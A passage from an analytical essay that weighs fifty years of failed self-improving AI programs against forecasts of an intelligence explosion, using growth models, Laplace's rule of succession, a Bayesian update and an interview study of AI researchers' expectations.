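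This explanation is plausible, but one can always say after a program stalls that it lacked insight. A useful version would have to state in advance which programs should take off. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises one such prediction by Yudkowsky. When people turn a process that is good at improving other processes on itself, it should either flatline or explode, and progress at anything like a human pace is extremely unlikely. AIDE² came close to flatlining. Anthropic's doubled pace looks much more like the middle outcome he considered so unlikely, although he could reply that people still run much of that loop, so nobody has yet turned the process fully on itself.

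Lenat attributed the failure of AM and Eurisko to their lack of ordinary knowledge about the world. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, so if he was right, they have much of what Eurisko lacked, and its failure is poor evidence about them.

The most precise argument against relying on the record concerns the automated share. Ord describes a model by Davidson and colleagues that starts from AI systems able to do research as well as people. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing power multiplied by *A*, the efficiency with which AI uses it. When better software doubles *A*, the research workforce doubles too. With computing power fixed, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to

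*A*^(1 + λ − β),

where λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2, and because it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. If β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.8 and the growth rate falls over time.

All of this depends on AI doing the whole job. Suppose AI does its share of research ten times as fast as people would and then becomes 1% faster. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole speeds up by 0.01% if that share is 10%, by 0.47% if it is 90%, and by the full 1% only if it is 100%. The early programs were at or below the bottom of this range, so their gains could hardly have fed back into research even if λ was much larger than β. Ord lists learned optimizers and the search for faster matrix multiplication as "minor examples" of partly automated research. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation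 of AI research "has only just begun" and that the point at which frictions will slow it is unknown.

This argument weakens the record as evidence about what happens near full automation, but the record is still evidence about how hard it is to get there. The automated share stayed small for nearly fifty years and then rose a great deal within about two years, but the remaining tasks may be the hardest.

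### What to count

An outside view needs a reference class, and the choice of class often decides the forecast. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls arguments over that choice "reference class tennis". One blogger had put the intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson put it in the class of transitions to faster growth, of which he counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago.

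Hanson's reference class supports very different forecasts. Four transitions in 600 million years make another one this century look very unlikely. But the gaps between them shrank by factors of about 300 and 200, and if the next gap had also shrunk 200-fold, a new transition would have come about fifty years after industry began. Three gaps are too few to extrapolate this trend.

Programs built to improve AI are a closer match, but there is more than one way to count them. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a count into a probability. It treats every case as a flip of the same coin and assumes at the start that the coin could have any bias with equal probability. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next case succeeds is

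1/(*n* + 2).

The past programs fall into six families: Eurisko and its predecessor, architecture search, AutoML, learned optimizers, chip and code optimizers, and self-editing agents. If success means setting off compounding progress, all six failed, and Laplace's rule of succession gives the next family a 1/8 chance, or 12.5%. Counting El Louadi's sixty years instead of the six families gives 1/62, or 1.6%.

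The two answers are closer than they look, because 1/62 is the chance for a single year. Over ten years, the same rule gives a 14% chance (10/71) of at least one success. The choice of unit matters much more if we count individual projects. After sixty failed projects, the rule gives the next one a 1/62 chance, but it gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the next sixty succeeds. The forecast then depends on how many projects people will start, and in 2026 they were starting a great many.

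The estimate also depends on how success is defined. If success only means a visible break in the pace of progress, Anthropic in 2026 may be the first case. With one success and six failures, the next case would have a 2/9, or 22%, chance of success.

A deeper problem is the assumption that every case has the same chance of compounding. Eurisko started from hand-written rules of thumb, while Claude writes most of a leading laboratory's code. If the chance of compounding depends on how much of the research a system can do, then an average over past cases mostly reflects how little of it those systems could do.

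### Three hypotheses and the same evidence

A Bayesian calculation compares how well each hypothesis predicted the record. For illustration, someone might start with a 20% belief that any automation of AI research compounds visibly, a 40% belief that it compounds only when automation is nearly complete, and a 40% belief that it never compounds.

If any automation compounds, fifty years without a visible break would be surprising, so the estimated chance of that record is 5%. If only near-full automation compounds, the record is what one would expect, though there was a small chance that some program would have gone further, so the estimate is 95%. If automation never compounds, the chance is 100%. Multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability by the matching chance and dividing by the sum of the products, 0.79, gives the updated probabilities.

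| Hypothesis | Starting belief | Chance of no visible break | Product | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any automation compounds | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Only near-full automation compounds | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 48% |
| Automation never compounds | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 51% |

The record nearly rules out the first hypothesis but barely separates the other two, whose odds shift only from 1:1 to 0.95:1. The 5% chance of seeing this record if the first hypothesis were true may be too low, since a small acceleration would have been hard to see in the data. At 30%, the first hypothesis keeps a 7% chance, and the other two remain almost equally likely.

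El Louadi is therefore right that the record should make people more sceptical, but mainly about the idea that a small, narrow program can start an intelligence explosion. Few people on the other side of the current debate hold that view. The record supports the claim that AI research will never compound only if one already assumes that claim or adds an argument about bottlenecks or rising difficulty.

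Anthropic's acceleration is new evidence, but a single doubling is consistent with both remaining hypotheses. Better tools can double the pace of research once without any later compounding, and someone who expects compounding only near full automation would also expect a partial speed-up before then. If the doubling is equally likely under both hypotheses, it doesn't favor either one.

The doubling is arguably somewhat less likely if automation never compounds, because the usual reasons for expecting no compounding, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, would also limit what AI labour could achieve now. If the doubling had a 30% chance under that hypothesis and a 50% chance under the other two, the probability of compounding near full automation would rise from 48% to 60%, and the probability that automation never compounds would fall from 51% to 38%. This shift is modest and would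 be smaller if much of the acceleration came from hiring or extra compute.

Stronger evidence would require measuring both the pace and the share of work that is automated. A pace that stays at twice the old rate while people still do a third of the work would again fit both hypotheses. The same pace with 95% or more of the work automated would count heavily against compounding, because that is close to the condition the early programs never met. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI does, which are useful for this reason.

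### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, shortly before the period in which METR measured the acceleration. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned limited compute as a constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

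These proportions don't represent the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some found through papers and workshops on self-improvement and others through contacts in an AI safety training programme. People who find the subject silly were probably less likely to accept.

The reasons behind the answers are more informative than the totals. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Academics described a sceptical culture shaped by decades of unfulfilled AI promises. One company researcher described hearing arguments for why AI would soon stall and watching them turn out to be false. Both were taking an outside view, the academics based on past promises about AI and the company researcher based on past objections to it.

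Company researchers and academics also have reasons to hold the views they do. Participants pointed out that believers often leave universities for the companies and that companies have to impress investors. Academics risk ridicule if they take an intelligence explosion seriously. Company researchers have better access to recent evidence, but that helps them judge the current pace of progress more than whether it will compound.

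### Hype and evaluation

Good's own forecasts also failed. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, reports that in 1962 Good guessed that an explosive development in science would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. These misses are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't test his main claim, which is about what would happen after such a machine existed.

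Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how overoptimistic the early field was. *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The argument that AI has always disappointed therefore relies partly on selecting the boldest predictions.

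The record is more useful as a guide to evaluating claims of self-improvement. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complained that nobody had reproduced Lenat's results and asked whether Eurisko might be a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. The worry was reasonable, since Lenat regularly pruned the program's rules. Outside tests of architecture search and VeLO showed that later programs had milder versions of the same problem.

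The same questions apply to new claims, including what a simple baseline would have achieved with the same compute and how much people contributed. METR's assessment was better than most of the early reports because an outside group carried it out, but Anthropic's redactions keep other researchers from repeating the analysis.
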